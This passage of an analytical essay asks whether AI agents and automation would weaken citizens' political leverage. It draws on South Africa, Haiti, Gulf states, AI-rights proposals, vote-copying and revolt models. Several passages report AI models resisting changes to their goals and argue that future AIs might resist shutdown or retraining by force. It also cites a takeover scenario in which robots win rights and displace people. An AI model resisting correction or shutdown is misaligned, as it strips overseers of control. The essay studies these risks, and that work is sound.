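These machines have not replaced soldiers. Ukraine lowered its minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 in 2024, the year of the Bakhmut attack. But the longer trend points towards smaller armies. Onorato and colleagues found that great powers mobilised fewer people once they had cruise missiles, although the researchers are less sure that missiles were the cause than they are about railways. If men won the vote because states needed so many of them for mass armies, that leverage may have been shrinking since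 the 1970s, well before AI.

International rules on autonomous weapons are weak so far. The United States asks for "appropriate levels" of human judgement in their use, while France wants a human to remain part of the decision, Al-Monitor reports. Before a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules (Le Poidevin, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026). States there agreed to hold talks aimed at regulating these weapons by 2028, but left open whether any rules would be binding (CNA, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). Even binding rules might not help protesters, because the convention behind the talks covers armed conflict and excludes riots and other internal disturbances.

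Police have automated the search for people more than the use of force against them. Software compares faces with photographs, and some departments send drones to emergency calls ahead of officers. People still make nearly all arrests, and officers controlled the robot that Dallas police used to kill a gunman in 2016.

Having a person involved doesn't guarantee that anyone will refuse a bad order. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Several people could have stopped the arrest, but none did. People can refuse only if they know enough to see that something is wrong and have time to act.

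### The people a ruler would still need

Armed forces still need people to decide whom to attack, and to launch, repair and supply the machines. Engineers have to keep the software working as the enemy adapts. Governing a population takes still more people. A drone can kill a protester, but it can't do most of the other jobs required, such as questioning suspects, guarding prisons and persuading officials to come to work.

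Automation could weaken people's power to refuse orders long before it replaced them all, because a ruler who needs fewer people can be more selective. Suppose a president wants to crush a protest in a city with 5,000 police officers, and needs 4,000 of them. If a quarter refuse, only 3,750 are left, and the plan fails. If machines let 400 people do the same job, the president has enough officers even if nine in ten refuse, because 500 are still willing. This assumes that the president can find the loyal ones, and that the others stay at home instead of defending the protesters.

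The few people left may be harder to replace, though. A president can train new riot police in months, but might need years to replace the engineers who maintain a fleet of drones. If 40 of them refused orders together, they could have as much leverage as thousands of officers once did, like the railway signallers who could stop half a country's production. But they would be easier to watch, bribe or threaten, and they might care about different things from other citizens.

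Some of the people who control the machines might not work for the state. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a drone attack on Russia's fleet, and the attack failed. Musk, whom Ukrainians had not elected, could block the operation alone, whereas it had taken thousands of conscripts to stop the generals in Algiers.

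## How have excluded workers won a voice, and could AI agents?

South Africa's white minority kept control of the army and police until it agreed to share power, and most of the troops stayed loyal. Black South Africans had few weapons and no vote for the national parliament. But they did most of the country's work, and in 1994 they won the vote.

### Foreigners in their own country

After winning South Africa's 1948 election, the National Party built apartheid, a system of racial rule. Africans made up about 70% of the population, and the government planned to make all of them citizens of separate states. A 1970 law assigned every African, including people born in Johannesburg, to one of ten "homelands", which together covered about 13% of the country. South Africa declared four homelands independent between 1976 and 1981, and about eight million people lost their South African citizenship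 as a result. No other country recognised the four new states.

South African industry still needed African workers. Africans needed an official pass to live in a city. The political scientist Elisabeth Jean Wood explains in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000) that a worker who lost a job for union activism could lose the pass too and have to leave for a homeland. Gulf employers have used the threat of deportation similarly. But unlike the Gulf states, which could replace most of their foreign workers, South African factories could not replace most of their African ones.

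White workers in South Africa gained a good deal from having the vote when the Africans who might replace them did not. In 1922 white miners near Johannesburg went on strike because the mine owners planned to give some of their jobs to Africans, who were paid much less. The government sent in troops and aircraft, about 200 people died, and the strike failed. Two years later white voters threw that government out, and its successor passed a law that reserved skilled mining jobs for whites. By about 1970 white gold miners earned roughly 20 times as much as black ones.

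Wood notes that even poorer white South Africans, without a business or a good job, received generous public services, which the country could afford only while it controlled black labour. So most white voters had a reason to defend the system.

### Strikes without leaders

On 9 January 1973 about 2,000 workers at a brick factory in Durban stopped work and demanded more than double their pay of about nine rand a week. By the end of March some 60,000 people in and around the city had gone on strike. Africans had almost no legal right to strike, so the workers avoided choosing leaders the police could arrest. When managers asked for a delegation, the crowd shouted its answers instead. Most strikers went back to work after winning small raises.

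African unions grew over the next few years, and in 1979 the government legalised them, partly because it hoped to supervise them. Wood describes how organisers used the reform to build a militant movement that demanded the vote as well as better pay. By the end of 1985 the largest union federation had about half a million members.

Legal unions could still lose strikes. In 1987 about 300,000 black miners went on strike for three weeks. The mining companies dismissed some 50,000 of them, and the rest returned without the raise they had asked for.

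The unrest went beyond strikes. In 1976 police shot schoolchildren who were protesting in Soweto, outside Johannesburg, and protests spread to other black townships. The townships rose again from 1984 to 1986, when residents stopped paying rent and boycotted white-owned shops. The government ended the uprising by declaring a state of emergency and arresting tens of thousands of activists, but people kept demanding the vote.

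### Why business leaders changed their minds

Wood argues that the government gave in because years of unrest changed what business owners wanted. Fear of losing a war doesn't explain it, since the army could contain the revolt. Owners had long relied on the state to keep black workers poorly paid and obedient, and the state relied on the owners' support. Once strikes, boycotts and sanctions had made this arrangement expensive, many owners decided they could do better under democracy and pressed the government to negotiate.

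Suppose a factory owner makes a profit of 100 in a normal year under apartheid. Under democracy, higher wages and taxes would cut that to 70, so the owner supports apartheid. Then unrest cuts the profit to 50. The police may keep control of the townships for another 20 years, but they can't restore the profit to 100. The owner now prefers democracy, though no more sympathetic to black workers than before.

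In September 1985 the chairman of Anglo American, South Africa's biggest mining company, led a group of businessmen to Zambia to meet the African National Congress (ANC), the main black opposition movement, which was banned in South Africa. Wood argues that unrest also gave black South Africans leaders whom the government could not leave out of any lasting settlement. President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC in February 1990 and released Nelson Mandela from prison. In the bargain that followed, the ANC accepted a market economy, and property owners got constitutional protection for what they owned. The ANC won 63% of the vote in April 1994.

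White South Africans lost their monopoly on political power but kept their votes and most of their wealth. Jamaica's planters had avoided sharing power by handing it to the British Crown, but white South Africans had no outside government to hand it to.

Sanctions are one of at least three other explanations for the end of apartheid, and they certainly hurt. In 1985 American banks stopped renewing short-term loans to South Africa, and the next year Congress restricted trade and investment over President Reagan's veto. But foreigners imposed most of these measures in response to the unrest and the government's repression, so the sanctions were partly a financial cost of the unrest.

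The end of the Cold War is a stronger rival explanation. De Klerk legalised the ANC less than three months after the Berlin Wall opened. White leaders had feared that an ANC government would be a Soviet ally, and that fear now made much less sense. The end of the Cold War probably explains the timing better than it explains the decision to talk at all, since officials had already been meeting Mandela in prison for years.

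The white share of the population also fell, from about a fifth in 1951 to about an eighth by 1990. That left fewer whites to staff the army and police and fill skilled jobs. As firms trained black workers for skilled jobs, strikes became more costly, so this explanation fits with Wood's.

Wood's other case, El Salvador, helps to separate the explanations. Landowners and the military there also resisted democracy for decades, then accepted it after a long revolt that they could contain but not end. El Salvador had no shrinking racial minority in power and faced no comparable sanctions, so neither factor seems essential. But its peace agreement came in January 1992, so the comparison can't rule out the end of the Cold War as a cause.

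### Haiti's slaves won by war

In 1789 nearly half a million enslaved people lived in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, alongside about 30,000 whites and nearly as many free people of colour. In August 1791 slaves in the north rose up, burned plantations and killed many of the owners. Two years later, with Spain and Britain attacking the colony, French officials there needed soldiers and declared the slaves free. France abolished slavery in all its colonies in 1794.

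Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to regain control. Black soldiers who had joined the French changed sides when they heard that France was restoring slavery on nearby Guadeloupe. Fighting and yellow fever destroyed the French army. The colony became independent as Haiti on 1 January 1804, and its ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, had most of the remaining French inhabitants killed. Haiti's 1805 constitution banned nearly all white people from owning property.

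Saint-Domingue's former ruling class lost everything, whereas white South Africans kept most of what they owned. One reason is that South African business owners could still make money with free workers who had a vote, while many planters in Saint-Domingue thought that free people would never grow sugar for them. In 1802, Napoleon's army gave those planters hope that slavery would return.

Haitians won their freedom, and many eventually got land, but they gained little political voice because the army that drove out the ruling class could also rule the people it had freed. Toussaint Louverture, the former slave who governed before Napoleon's invasion, made himself governor for life and forced field workers back onto the plantations, and Dessalines later became emperor.

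### Does a democracy owe its workers citizenship?

Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that a democracy must offer citizenship to its guest workers, whom he compared to Athens's metics. He accepted that a country may decide whom to let in, but held that people who live there, do its work and obey its laws must be able to help make those laws. Otherwise citizens rule over others without their consent, which Walzer considered a form of tyranny. He thought citizens who don't want to share the vote with new people should do the work themselves.

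By this standard the homelands were a fraud, because a person who lived in Soweto and worked in Johannesburg was subject to South African law regardless of which passport they held. The standard requires less of Luxembourg, because its cross-border commuters go home each night to countries where they can vote.

The economist Martin Ruhs raised a serious difficulty in *The Price of Rights* (2013). He compared labour migration programmes in 46 countries and found that those more open to low-skilled workers tended to give them fewer rights. Suppose a rich country would admit 100,000 temporary workers, but only 20,000 if all of them could become citizens. Under Walzer's rule, 80,000 people would miss out on jobs that might have paid several times what they earned at home, and many of them would gladly have taken those jobs without a vote.

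Walzer answers that migrants' agreement to come doesn't settle the matter, because they remain subject to laws they can't change for as long as they stay. That is persuasive for someone who has lived in a country for 20 years, but less so for someone who comes for two harvests. Both arguments are about people whose lives can go well or badly, and it is unclear whether that is true of AI agents.

### Could AI agents go on strike?

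Companies design AI agents to do the work that users give them. An agent may refuse to help someone build a weapon, but it does so because its developer trained it to, not to gain something for itself. This design doesn't always succeed. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) cites tests in which AI models resisted attempts to change their goals. But if a model refused to work, its developer could retrain it or go back to an older version more easily than even Kuwait could replace its striking cleaners.

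Researchers also disagree about whether AI agents have interests that anyone could harm. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI would have some kind of inner experience within ten years. It also says that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. Anthropic calls the moral status of its model "deeply uncertain". In April 2026 its researchers reported finding structures inside the model that resemble emotions and affect its behaviour, but cautioned that this doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

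Asking the agents doesn't help much either, because a company can train an agent to say that it suffers or that it doesn't.

### The case for giving AI legal rights

Salib and Goldstein argue for AI rights without claiming that AI can suffer. They worry about future systems that are as capable as people and have goals people don't share. The company that owns such a system would want to switch it off or retrain it. The system would expect this and try to prevent it, perhaps by force.

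Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace to a war between them. In an invented example, peace is worth 3 to each side, and a war that both start is worth 1. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. An attacker gets 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent, and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one, so both attack.

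One proposed remedy is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that the two sides could trade. If future trade adds 10 to what each side gets from peace, peace is worth 13, more than the 4 a side would get by attacking a peaceful partner. Trade doesn't remove all the danger, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

A simple right not to be switched off would do much less, in their view. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more powerful, and the right would benefit the AI only by making its owner worse off.

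The argument depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems would otherwise have no reason to trade with them. They hope that people could keep working even if AI did every job better. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because her half hour is worth $500. In the same way, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its buildings and save the chips for more valuable work. But if it is short of energy, people compete with it, because they need energy to live.

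*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that such work would pay enough. If companies can keep copying AI workers, wages could fall to the cost of running one more copy. That may be too little for a person to live on, even if human labour still has some value.

Other proposals go further. *Against Coercion* (2026) calls for AI systems to own the computing power they need to run and their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Salib and Goldstein compare the rights they propose for AI systems to those corporations already have. Corporations generally can't vote, so an AI system could have these rights without getting the vote.

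Economic rights might lead to a political voice. South Africa let Africans join legal unions 15 years before it let them vote, and they used the unions to demand the vote. An AI system that owned property would have a stake in tax law and money to spend on changing it.

### American states say no

Several American states have moved to rule out legal rights for AI. Idaho was the first, with a 2022 law that also denied personhood to animals, objects and the environment. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that the Idaho law's sponsor warned of orangutans with rights, trees that owned themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

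Utah followed with Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which forbids state and local government to recognise AI, bodies of water, plants or the weather as legal persons. The code defines legal personhood to include the rights of a person "other than an individual", which includes corporations. So the ban seems to cover human rights and also the business rights that Salib and Goldstein want.

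Tennessee excluded AI from the legal definition of "person" in April 2026. FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, lists the votes as 93 to 2 and 26 to 6. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions attempts to run AI systems for office in Wyoming and abroad. In Wyoming, a man ran for mayor of Cheyenne in 2024, promised to let a chatbot make the decisions, and won about 3% of the vote.

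Some accounts also include North Dakota, but Liebman notes that its legislature removed the ban from the bill and passed only a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's House approved a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) showed no action after April. A bill in Ohio would declare that AI systems are not conscious. In November, Trau's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported that the state had no substantial AI rules.

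The supporters' best argument is that the laws would stop companies from shifting responsibility for accidents onto their software, which was the Oklahoma sponsor's aim, according to The Regulatory Review. The article accepts this aim but objects that none of the laws expires or requires a review as the science changes. Legislators can repeal them, so the laws can't guarantee much about 2040. States didn't need these laws to keep AI agents from voting, because only citizens can vote in state elections.

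### One copy, one vote

If a country treated its AI agents like any other workers and gave each of them a vote, copying would be a problem. *Ideas wanted*, a discussion of software copies of human minds, points out that "one person, one vote" assumes nobody can copy a voter. Shulman and Bostrom note that copying could let digital minds outnumber people very quickly, and that it is unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same one running twice.

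In an invented country, ten million citizens vote on a tax on AI companies. Six million support it and four million oppose it. One company runs 100,000 agents that also have votes, and all of them oppose the tax. The company doubles the number of these agents every month.

| Months of copying | Agents' votes | Votes for the tax | Votes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 6,000,000 | 4,100,000 |
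| 3 | 800,000 | 6,000,000 | 4,800,000 |
| 4 | 1,600,000 | 6,000,000 | 5,600,000 |
| 5 | 3,200,000 | 6,000,000 | 7,200,000 |

The tax loses after five months, though no citizen has changed sides. The company needed just over two million votes to win. If it costs $10 to run a copy long enough to register and vote, those votes cost about $20 million, and the company can delete the copies the next morning. A political party would need 18 years to raise two million new human voters.

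The country could make agents wait too, but a company could start copying them earlier. The country could give all the copies of one agent a single vote, but then the company would make two million slightly different agents, and officials would have to decide how different two agents must be to count as two voters. *Against Coercion* leaves the question of how to count copies to public debate.

A country could cap AI agents' votes at 10% of the total. With ten million citizens voting, the agents would have about 1.1 million votes. If they all voted the same way, they would decide every close election. A 60–40 majority of citizens would still win, but a 55–45 majority would lose, because 4.5 million votes plus the agents' 1.1 million is more than 5.5 million.

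### Who would control the agents' votes?

The secret ballot gave Roman voters some protection from their patrons, but it wouldn't protect AI agents from their owner. An owner can shape what the agents want before they vote, so the owner of a million agents would in effect have a million votes.

American slaveholders gained political power when their slaves, who could not vote, counted toward the South's seats in Congress. In the City of London, the capital's financial district, businesses still appoint voters for local elections, and those with more workers can appoint more. If a rule like that counted AI agents as workers, a firm could gain voters by renting computers to run more agents.

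A company would do best if its AI agents could vote but remained under its control. If the agents owned themselves, the company would lose its most valuable property, and they might vote to tax it.

Citizens could lose their voice even if no owner controlled the agents. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots win legal rights, partly because many people see them as friends and partly because companies have trained many of them to argue for their own sentience. The robots take most jobs and pay their makers small dividends. People become a minority of voters and can't stop the robots from covering farmland with solar panels, and most people starve. The paper presents this as something to avoid, not a forecast, and much of it could happen without robots voting. When white South Africans became a minority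 of the electorate in 1994, they did not face this danger of starvation, because the new majority needed food as much as they did.

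## Which of these patterns would hold when AI agents do most of the work?

AI agents could weaken citizens, even without getting a vote, by doing the work that governments and employers now need people to do. They don't do most of that work yet. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites several forecasts that workers' share of national income would fall steeply if machines could do every job better and more cheaply than a person. Some researchers expect that citizens would also lose political power, for reasons involving the state, its revenue and the interests of the rich.

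### A state that needs nobody

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence governments both deliberately, for instance by voting, and without trying. The second kind of influence exists because a government can't function unless people pay its taxes, staff its police and army, and run its courts and offices. A clerk who quietly ignores a cruel rule restrains the government a little, whether or not the clerk votes.

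Earlier rulers who stopped needing their citizens for one thing usually still needed them for another. Rome stopped taxing its citizens but still needed them as soldiers. Kuwait's emirs didn't need their citizens' taxes or most of their work, but wanted their support after Iraq invaded. A government that used AI to run its offices, police and army might not need its citizens' taxes, work, military service or support. No state has ever been in that position, so we can't learn from history how one would behave.

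The change could happen without anyone planning it, because a country that kept human officials and soldiers might fall behind a rival that replaced them, which would give each country a reason to keep automating. Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue throughout. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and voters would find those laws increasingly hard to follow.

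But a government that doesn't need people's money may still need their votes. If AI companies paid all of a country's taxes, the finance minister would no longer need a nurse's income tax, but the minister's party would still need the nurse's vote at the next election. Citizens would lose their power only if something also stopped elections from working. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and that government could become too complicated for voters to judge. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that oversight is already weakening as companies such as Palantir build AI into the departments that handle tax, health care and defence. Both dangers are plausible, but both could arise while people still did most of the work.

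### Is AI like oil?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine suggest why a government might neglect its citizens. Governments build schools and roads partly because people with good education and transport earn more and pay more tax. A state that gets its money from oil gains less from building a school. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect as oil, because it takes enormous investment, a few companies are likely to control it, and those companies could make money without employing many people. Parents might still want a human teacher for their children, but the government would have no financial reason to pay one.

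They expect AI to be worse than oil in some ways. Oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to build other industries and train people to work in them. An oil state also needs people to run its army and government offices.

Living standards in this comparison are less bleak than they first seem. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had lived under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. So *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, is wrong to say that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

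Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich rulers spend money on their people when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, took power in 1970 in the middle of a rebellion. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but doubt that this fear would help people much in an AI state, which could use surveillance to find plotters early and cheap drones to defeat an uprising.

AI also differs from oil in who gets the money. Gulf oil revenue goes straight to the ruler's government, whereas AI agents mostly belong to companies, which the government would have to tax. Norway can tax its oil companies at 78% partly because an oilfield can't leave the country. An AI company could copy its models to another country in hours, although it would need data centres and electricity there. So an AI state might depend on its taxpayers, but on very few of them. Its government would be less like Kuwait's and more like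 the king who had to call off a war to stop a merchant's ships from leaving.

### Would the rich still pay for schools?

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is more concerned with the wealthy than with the state. European elites accepted public schools, health care and a wider vote partly because they needed skilled, healthy workers and feared strikes and riots. If machines did the work and watched for unrest, both reasons would disappear. The rich would then gain nothing by funding public education or a universal basic income. They would need other people less than feudal lords did, who relied on them to grow food, keep accounts and shoe horses.

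Taxes could disappear too. In one of Carvalho's examples, a family that owns a car factory sells the cars and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners. The government can tax the profit, the wages and the shopping. If the family used the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, it would hardly buy or sell anything, and most of those taxes would bring in nothing. (The government could still tax the land and the factory.)

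There is already some evidence that surveillance can reduce unrest. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China bought facial recognition systems after protests, and that the systems helped prevent further protests.

However, the rich compete with one another, and they need other people for more than their work. Rivals look for supporters, as the Kuwaiti sheikh did when he had Bedouins registered as citizens. Gulf rulers also pay for schools and universities even though foreigners do most of the work, so a need for workers can't be the only reason to educate people.

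Carvalho presents this collapse as an unlikely worst case. That seems right for the most extreme version, in which the elite lets everyone else die. In a milder version, schools get worse because nobody powerful relies on them. This is much more plausible, since something like it may have happened to white schooling in the American South.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has imagined a happier future, a "Digital Athens" where machines do the work slaves once did and everyone has time for art and ideas. Carvalho objects that Brynjolfsson takes democracy's survival for granted. The comparison with Athens is also inaccurate, since most Athenian citizens worked for a living.

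### Comparing AI with earlier workforces

Companies own AI agents and can copy them in minutes. The agents may displace citizens' work instead of adding to it, and they may also do the policing. No earlier workforce combined all these features, so each historical pattern applies only partly to AI.

| Pattern | Earlier examples | What AI shares with them | What is different | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
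| Citizens lose leverage | Rome after 167 BC; the Gulf | Rulers and employers can get money or work elsewhere | AI could replace workers, taxpayers and police at the same time | Probably, if AI displaces citizens |
| Benefits continue without voice | The Gulf; Rome under the emperors | The money doesn't depend on citizens' work | Companies would receive it before the government did | Only while somebody has a reason to pay |
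| Citizenship narrows as it gains value | Athens from 451 BC; Kuwait since 2024 | Each new citizen reduces the others' share | New citizens' work and taxes would no longer make up for this | Probably |
| Owners of the workforce gain power over other citizens | The American South; Jamaica | A minority of citizens owns the workers | Owners can copy the workers, and may not need other citizens as guards | Very likely, unless ownership is widespread |
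| Old institutions hold | Norway; Luxembourg | Elections are older than the new source of money | Both countries still need their citizens' work or taxes | Uncertain |

### Who could still go on strike?

Kuwait had to bring in new cleaners from abroad to replace the ones it deported, but a company could replace striking accountants by starting more copies of an AI agent, perhaps the same afternoon. Accountants who had already lost their jobs to AI would have no labor to withhold.

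People who do what machines can't might have a lot of leverage for a while. Suppose making a vaccine takes 100 steps and AI does 98 of them. The people who do the other two can stop all production, as the railway signallers could. Drago and Laine expect people to keep some manual work until robots improve, so electricians and nurses may keep this leverage longer than accountants.

But a company that loses money in a strike has a strong reason to automate those two steps next. American planners helped move Europe from coal to oil partly to weaken the miners. The remaining workers might also use their leverage only for themselves, as Kuwait's oil workers did. Nobody knows how long such bottlenecks will last. If a few always remain, they will protect the people who work at them more than they protect citizens in general.

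The leverage that workers lose passes to whoever controls the agents, because they can now withhold the agents' work. Carvalho points out that AI companies could cut off a country's access, which would be equivalent to calling a national strike. A government can also cut off access. Leicht recounts in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* how the Trump administration, in a dispute with Anthropic, used export controls that in effect cut off global access to Claude Fable 5, then the leading model.

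Southern slaveholders needed poor white men to ride in the slave patrols, which gave those men some influence. An AI company whose machines guarded its data centres wouldn't need such allies. This matters less if almost anyone can run a good agent cheaply, because citizens would then own much of the workforce. Carvalho thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had made such wide access more likely by releasing a cheap and capable model in January 2025. Leicht, writing in 2026, expects the cost of computing to make it harder for others to keep up with the leading companies.

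### Who would share the money?

Gulf rulers pay their citizens, which shows that people can live well without doing work that anyone needs. But as Kulveit and colleagues point out, citizens who live on government payments depend on the government, whereas a government that lives on taxes depends on its citizens being productive. A basic income could therefore solve poverty and still make people more cautious about opposing those in power. Kuwaitis who may lose a salary along with their citizenship already have this reason to keep quiet.

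Payments would also make citizenship more valuable and more tempting to restrict. Suppose a tax on AI companies raises $1 trillion a year for a country's 100 million citizens, or $10,000 each. If the country makes ten million migrants citizens, each share falls to about $9,100. Today those migrants might pay enough tax to make up the difference. If AI did the jobs they came to do, they would probably pay very little, and existing citizens would have a clearer financial reason to keep them out. A government could also take citizenship away from ten million of the original 100 million, which would raise everyone else's payment to about $11,100.

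Most of the world's people might have no such payment to defend. Leicht counts 193 countries without a leading AI developer to tax and regulate. A Portuguese translator could lose work to an American AI company while most of the company's taxes went to the US government. Like a Nepali electrician in Qatar, the translator would lack the citizenship that brings the payment, but unlike the electrician, they wouldn't have the job either. Leicht expects countries without a leading developer to keep getting richer, though much more slowly than the leaders. These countries would have little say over how the technology developed.

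### When would a revolt pay?

People who can't strike might still revolt, but automated policing would make success less likely. Acemoglu's basic model leaves this out because it assumes that every revolt succeeds. To include it, suppose that a revolt succeeds with probability *p* and that a failed revolt leaves people with nothing. As before, the rich receive a share θ of income, everyone else receives 1 − θ, and the fighting destroys a share μ of the economy. On average, a revolt pays if

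*p*(1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

With θ at 0.9, people who stay quiet receive 0.1 of the country's income. With μ at 0.6, a successful revolt would give them 0.4. So the chance of success has to be greater than 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for revolting to be worthwhile. In the table, μ stays at 0.6 and the share that goes to the rich varies.

| Share going to the rich (θ) | Share left for everyone else | Chance of success needed |
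|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 12.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.5% |

AI could therefore make people more willing to revolt even while reducing their chance of success. Suppose θ rises from 0.7 to 0.9 while better surveillance cuts the chance of success from 50% to 30%. A revolt wouldn't have been worthwhile before, because it needed a 75% chance of success, but it would be now. If surveillance cut the chance to 10%, a revolt still wouldn't be worthwhile, even though people would receive a much smaller share.

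The same condition gives the smallest share that would keep people quiet. If a revolt has a 25% chance of succeeding, the rich must leave everyone else at least 10% of income. If stronger policing cuts that chance to 5%, 2% is enough. Suppose workers used to earn 60 in an economy of 100, and AI increases the economy to 1,000. A 10% share would be worth 100, so people would be better off than when they worked. A 2% share would be worth 20, a third of what they used to earn.

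This is a rough guide at best. Many people would refuse a gamble that could leave them with nothing, even if they would gain on average, and each would rather others took the risk. A revolt might also capture less than people hoped. If owners could delete their models or run them from another country, μ might be 0.8 instead of 0.6, and with θ at 0.9 the revolt would need a 50% chance of success.

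A smaller share of income doesn't always mean lower pay, either. Autor and Kausik estimate that workers' share in twelve industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise their wages, so a technology that lowered the share could raise their pay. Someone whose wages had doubled might not risk prison for a larger share, a possibility the condition above leaves out.

### Would owners tolerate democracy?

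*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a government that represents the owners of capital and can limit automation, share money with workers or pay for repression. If it could only limit automation, it would choose the level of automation that maximized total wages, because badly paid workers are more likely to revolt. The paper repeats an ancient story in which the Roman emperor Vespasian refused to use a machine for moving heavy columns because he had to let the poor earn their food.

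In the model, wages fall relative to profits as automation spreads, so owners have to share more money to keep workers from revolting. Repression costs the same share of output at any level of automation. Owners therefore eventually choose repression, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. This remains true when companies can also invent new jobs for people.

The model can also start with a democracy, in which workers are the majority and tax owners as heavily as they can. Suppose almost all income goes to owners, and a repressive regime would cost them 30% of output and leave a 5% chance of losing everything in a revolt. They would keep 66.5% of output on average (95% of 70%), so they would prefer to overthrow a democracy that taxed them at more than 33.5%. If AI cut the cost of repression to 10% of output, they would keep 85.5% on average, and the highest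 tax they would accept would fall to 14.5%.

This argument gives somebody a reason to end elections, which the other arguments lack. But it assumes that owners can act together and seize power whenever they like. Real owners compete with one another, and they could lose their own property in a coup, as rich Romans did in 43 BC. Owners also have options between paying heavy taxes and overthrowing the government, such as lobbying and campaign donations. Acemoglu and colleagues leave these for later work, but note that they could prevent a coup by making democracy less expensive for the rich. Citizens would then still have elections but would get less from them.

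South African business owners turned against repression because they needed black workers back in the mines and factories. Owners whose AI agents kept working through unrest would have much less reason to negotiate.

### Governments still live on wages

Rich democracies still depend heavily on workers' taxes. In the average OECD country, personal income tax and social security contributions together bring in about half of all tax revenue. Most of that comes from work, and the rest from pensions and investments. Taxes on spending bring in nearly another third, and people pay for much of that spending out of their wages. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of revenue in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse*.

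Given these figures, governments would have good reason to worry about large job losses. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI systems are not taxable persons, so a company that replaces an employee with an agent may stop paying payroll tax on the job. The former employee may also need unemployment benefit. Suppose a government collects 100 in tax, with 50 from wages and 12 from company profits. If half of the wage taxes disappeared, it would have to collect 37 from companies to replace them, about three times as much as before. It would also lose some tax on spending.

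Profits should rise if companies save on wages, so the government might be able to maintain its revenue by taxing them. But it would then depend on a few large companies for that revenue. Carvalho expects the government to strike a deal in which AI companies pay more and gain power over how the money is spent. Ordinary taxpayers would lose influence to the companies' owners, even if total revenue stayed the same.

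Drago and Laine suggest watching for the point at which a rich country's revenue looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of Congo. Those three governments treat their citizens very differently, so revenue alone is a poor warning sign. A better one might be how many taxpayers a government could lose without running short of money. If three companies paid most of the tax, a threat by one of them to leave would matter more than a tax strike by a million nurses.

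### People can still vote

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, responds to the fear of disempowerment by pointing out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Leicht similarly points out that the US government could tax the leading AI companies, take them over or ban some automation. Companies that want to avoid such measures have a reason to offer the public something first.

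Voters have that power today, but people still do most of the work in the United States, so current elections can't show how much a vote would be worth once machines did that work.

Voters may act before AI agents do most of the work. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing trends that only reinforce one another and a society that slides towards disaster without real opposition. If savers expect a bank to fail, they take out their money and it does fail. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might similarly organise against it years before it could.

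Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape both policy and public opinion. Jedlička wants to show that other futures are possible, which is easier than showing that the opposition would win. White South African miners lost their strike in 1922 and won protection soon afterwards by voting, but the mines still needed them. Voters who waited until AI had taken their jobs would have only their votes to rely on.

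Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives, but think the incentives outweigh them in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that almost all farming societies became strict hierarchies. They also cite research on ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, and power spread more widely.

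Athens was a farming society too, yet its poor male citizens kept a strong political voice for most of two centuries. If AI changed institutions as slowly, several generations of citizens could lose their jobs and still have an effective vote. But governments and companies can adopt AI much faster than ancient armies adopted iron, so the change might come sooner.

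## What could keep citizens powerful when the state no longer needs their work?

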